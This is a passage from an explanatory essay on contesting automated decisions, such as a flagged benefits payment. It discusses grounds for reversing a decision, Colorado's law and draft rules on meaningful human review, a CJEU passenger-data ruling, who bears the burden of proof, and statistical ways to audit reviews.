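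Even with a score of 90%, the office could correct her payment but not accuse her of fraud, because it had no evidence of intent. A score of 30% justifies opening her file, which the office has already done. It should now restore her March payment, ask the bakery to correct its report so that the wages don't reappear, and close the check.

### Two grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a decision-maker should, by its own standards, reverse a decision if equally good models disagree, if the model used wrong input values, or if the decision-maker neglected overruling evidence from outside the model's inputs.

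They prove a short theorem about wrong inputs. It assumes that the model makes the warranted decision for any set of true features. If a person proves that her features are *x* and not the *x̃* on file, and the model's decision for *x* is different, then the original decision was epistemically incorrect. This is a strong assumption, but they point out that an office could reject it only by questioning the model it relied on for the original decision.

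To use this ground, Ms A needs to see the values on file and have someone rerun the model with the corrected ones. Rerunning it could also help people whose true values are uncertain. If a self-employed applicant's income varies between £1,500 and £2,500 a month, the reviewer can try both figures. If the decision changes, he shouldn't treat the model's answer as settled.

For overruling evidence, let *X* be the model's inputs and *E* the new facts. The evidence overrules the decision if

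*d_X(x)* ≠ *d_{X,E}(x, e)*

which means that the decision warranted by the inputs alone differs from the one warranted once the new facts are included. The model may have done nothing wrong. Ms A's stay in hospital could be evidence of this kind, if it explains the late forms and makes a flag unwarranted.

To use this ground, Ms A needs to know which inputs the model used, so that she can tell what was missing, and she needs a way to submit evidence to someone with the power to act on it. She doesn't need to query the model. Nobody has a model that can calculate *d_{X,E}* for whatever evidence people bring, so she and the reviewer have to argue about how much hers matters. They can estimate this roughly by multiplying odds, but the multiplier is often a guess. Sometimes no such evidence exists. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a borrower who is a bad risk on every available fact, but who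 later wins the lottery and repays the loan.

The bakery's reply doesn't fit either definition exactly, because wages were never an input to the model. It corrects a fact the caseworker used, and Ms A needed only to see the wage record to obtain it.

### Colorado's definition of a meaningful review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, employment, housing, education and public benefits. If an automated system materially influences a decision that goes against someone, that person can ask for *meaningful human review*. The reviewer must be trained to review the decision and have the authority to approve, modify or override it. The reviewer must consider relevant, available primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations,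 the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

This is a good definition, but the right is narrower than it suggests. Companies must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". People can have false data corrected but not a score or prediction. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights.

Ms A might not be able to use the law. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technologies, and the office could argue that its model is such a technology. She could reply that the model is also used to find honest mistakes, and that the law expressly covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits. It would be strange if she lost her right to a review because the office suspected her of fraud rather than a mistake.

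A lawsuit has also made the law's start date less certain. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the Colorado law that this one replaces. In May, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that the case could delay the new law. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the date by which companies must comply.

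The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. It requires the reviewer to work out which kind of review could change the result. If the system may have malfunctioned, the reviewer can have it corrected and run again. If it lacked important information, the reviewer would usually have to read the evidence the person sends. These two options roughly match the two grounds for reversal.

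In one of the draft's examples, a property company refuses to renew a tenant's lease because a system predicts that she won't pay. The system's data include breaches of her rental agreement but not the later findings that some weren't her fault. The system has no input for those findings, so running it again wouldn't help, and the reviewer has to read them himself. In a second example, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, yet the system still predicts that she won't. In that case the reviewer has to examine the system, and if the company can't fix it, he decides again from her evidence.

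The draft also requires the reviewer to give reasons that are specific to the evidence and "not a recitation of the ADMT's general logic" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology). A less sensible provision treats a full reversal as a sign that the review was meaningful. A reviewer could reverse decisions at random, and one who calls the employer and then confirms the decision has still done a proper review.

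The draft is weaker on what the company must tell people at the start. In one sample notice, the main reason given for a higher deposit is a score of 82 out of 100 for the likelihood of property damage, based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. Many tenants would read this as an 82% chance. The reviewer would have to ask what in the tenant's rental history affected the score and how many tenants with a score of 82 had damaged anything.

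Businesses have objected to several of these rules, including the August draft's request for a reviewer who, whenever feasible, neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. SIFMA (2026), a financial industry association, argues that competence and authority matter, not organisational separation. Independence still seems worth the trouble when someone's home or income is at stake. An experienced colleague may notice more than an outsider, but a reviewer whose own manager made the decision may be afraid to use their formal authority.

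The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that the draft's section on human review still requires more than the law does.

### The EU's passenger-data ruling

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive already requires people to review a system's matches one by one. Airlines send booking data to national units, whose software compares passengers with police databases and risk criteria. The CJEU upheld the directive in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) in 2022 but interpreted it strictly. The judges noted that individual review had found at least five out of six matches in 2018 and 2019 to be mistaken, so a match was even weaker evidence than Ms A's flag.

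The directive required a human to review every match. The court said the units must give their staff clear and objective criteria for judging whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, and whether the system has discriminated. They must also document the reviews so that others can check them. The authorities may not base a harmful decision on the automated result alone, and where appropriate they must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. The court also wanted the risk criteria to include exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones.

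The court ruled out self-learning systems that change the criteria without human involvement, partly because it might be impossible to work out why such a system had picked someone. If a passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the evidence, the criteria and how the software works, and the passenger must be able to do the same except where state security prevents it.

Colorado's definition covers who the reviewer is and what the reviewer considers, while the CJEU also requires common criteria for the reviewer's decisions. An office needs both, because without common criteria, two well-trained reviewers could read the same wage record and the same denial, and one could restore the payment while the other confirmed the correction.

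### Who has to prove what

Ms A can't easily prove that she never worked at a bakery, but the bakery can check in a few minutes. The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Kerr v Department for Social Development* (2004). A man in Northern Ireland had claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral, and his entitlement depended partly on the circumstances of relatives he had lost touch with. Baroness Hale described benefit decisions as a cooperative investigation. Claimants must provide the information they can, but when the department is the one that can find something out, it must take the steps needed to do so.

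In Ms A's case, the office therefore has to prove the facts on which it takes her money. She has to tell it which fact she disputes and provide any evidence she can reasonably get. A denial would oblige the office to check the fact, but wouldn't win the case. Even if dishonest claimants denied everything, the checks would catch most of them.

Colorado's August draft goes further. If a company got personal data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough to establish that the data is wrong. Ms A's word alone wouldn't be enough, because the office has the employer's report. The draft also puts the burden on the company to prove that a review would not be commercially reasonable.

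The October draft also presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at its output about the person and the outcome was consistent with that output. Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful employee may reach the same conclusion independently. The Dane County trial supports the objection, since judges who never saw the tool's recommendation made decisions that matched it in 70% of cases. But a company can rebut the presumption with records made at the time, such as ones showing that the employee independently reviewed substantial information. It seems fair to ask the company for these records, since only it has them.

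Someone also has to bear the cost while the review goes on. The August draft allows 45 days for a review and would suspend the decision during that time where possible. SIFMA argues that the attorney general has no authority to require this. Whether or not that is right in Colorado, the case for suspending decisions about benefits is strong. If Ms A turns out to owe money, the office can usually recover it later, but she can't postpone her rent for 45 days.

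### Full and light reviews

An office can't investigate every complaint in this depth. A full review is worth its cost *C* when

*q* × *s* × *H* > *C*

where *q* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *s* is the share of wrong decisions that the review would catch, and *H* is the harm a wrong decision does. Suppose a full review costs £200 and catches 80% of wrong decisions. With the wage record on file, the chance that the office is wrong about Ms A is about 10%. If wrongly stopping her benefit would do £5,400 of harm, as we assumed for a false accusation, the review prevents £432 of harm on average. If a shop is equally likely to be wrong when it refuses someone a store card, and a wrong refusal does £50 of harm, the same review prevents only £4.

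In the August draft, whether a review is commercially reasonable similarly depends on factors such as the size and reversibility of the harm, the value of reading the evidence, the cost and the company's resources. A review is presumed reasonable if the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need, such as housing. In the draft's store card example, the reviewer only checks that the system worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the shop's minimum.

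In that light review, nobody checks that the credit score is accurate or belongs to the applicant, which is the first of the seven questions. She can ask for corrections separately, but only if she suspects an error. Even in a light review, the reviewer should show her the main facts and ask whether they are right, which costs almost nothing. The £50 estimate could also be too low. If every shop in town buys the same score, one mistake may shut her out of all of them.

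Freiesleben and colleagues accept that their proposals could be expensive and could expose trade secrets. But they reply that a right to contest decisions may be meaningless without the evidence needed to use it, and that an organisation that cannot provide this evidence should perhaps not automate the decision. Their argument is persuasive for benefits and parole, but the rule would be harsh for store cards, where a quick check of the facts would catch many mistakes.

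### Checking many explanations at once

Some faults only show up when a reviewer compares many files. One letter that blames "inconsistencies in your records" may seem a little vague, but if 70 out of 100 letters contain the same phrase, the office probably isn't giving reasons at all. Some repetition is reasonable, because many people do leave wages off their forms, but the employer, month and amount should differ. A simple test is to remove the names from 20 letters and ask someone to match them to their files. If she can't, the reasons are too vague for the claimants to check.

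Offices often also report how many decisions they reverse on appeal, but this figure depends on who appeals. In the earlier example of 200 corrected payments, 10 corrections were wrong whichever letter the office sent. If reviewers decided every appeal correctly, they would reverse 5 of 100 appealed decisions (5%) when the letter gave no explanation, and 9 of 47 (19%) when it named the employer, month and amount. The office made the same number of mistakes in both cases, so a manager who set a target for reducing reversals would be rewarding the letter with no explanation.

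A low rate may also mean that reviewers defer to the original decision. The office can test this by mixing in some files with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also recheck 100 randomly chosen decisions that nobody appealed. If it finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such decisions are wrong, because if 3% were wrong, the chance of finding none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

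The office should test its stated confidence in the same way. Suppose caseworkers gave each of 200 claims last year about a 90% chance of being wrong, and independent checks found that 150 were wrong. That is 75% (95% interval about 69% to 80%), so the caseworkers were overconfident.

An average can also hide large differences between groups. Suppose 50 of the 200 claimants lived in shared houses, and 25 of their claims were wrong, compared with 125 of the other 150. The caseworkers' 90% was a little too high for most claimants, whose actual rate was 83%, but far too high for people in shared houses, whose rate was 50%. Until the office finds out why, caseworkers should stop using the 90% figure for people in shared houses and look for further evidence before they correct a payment.
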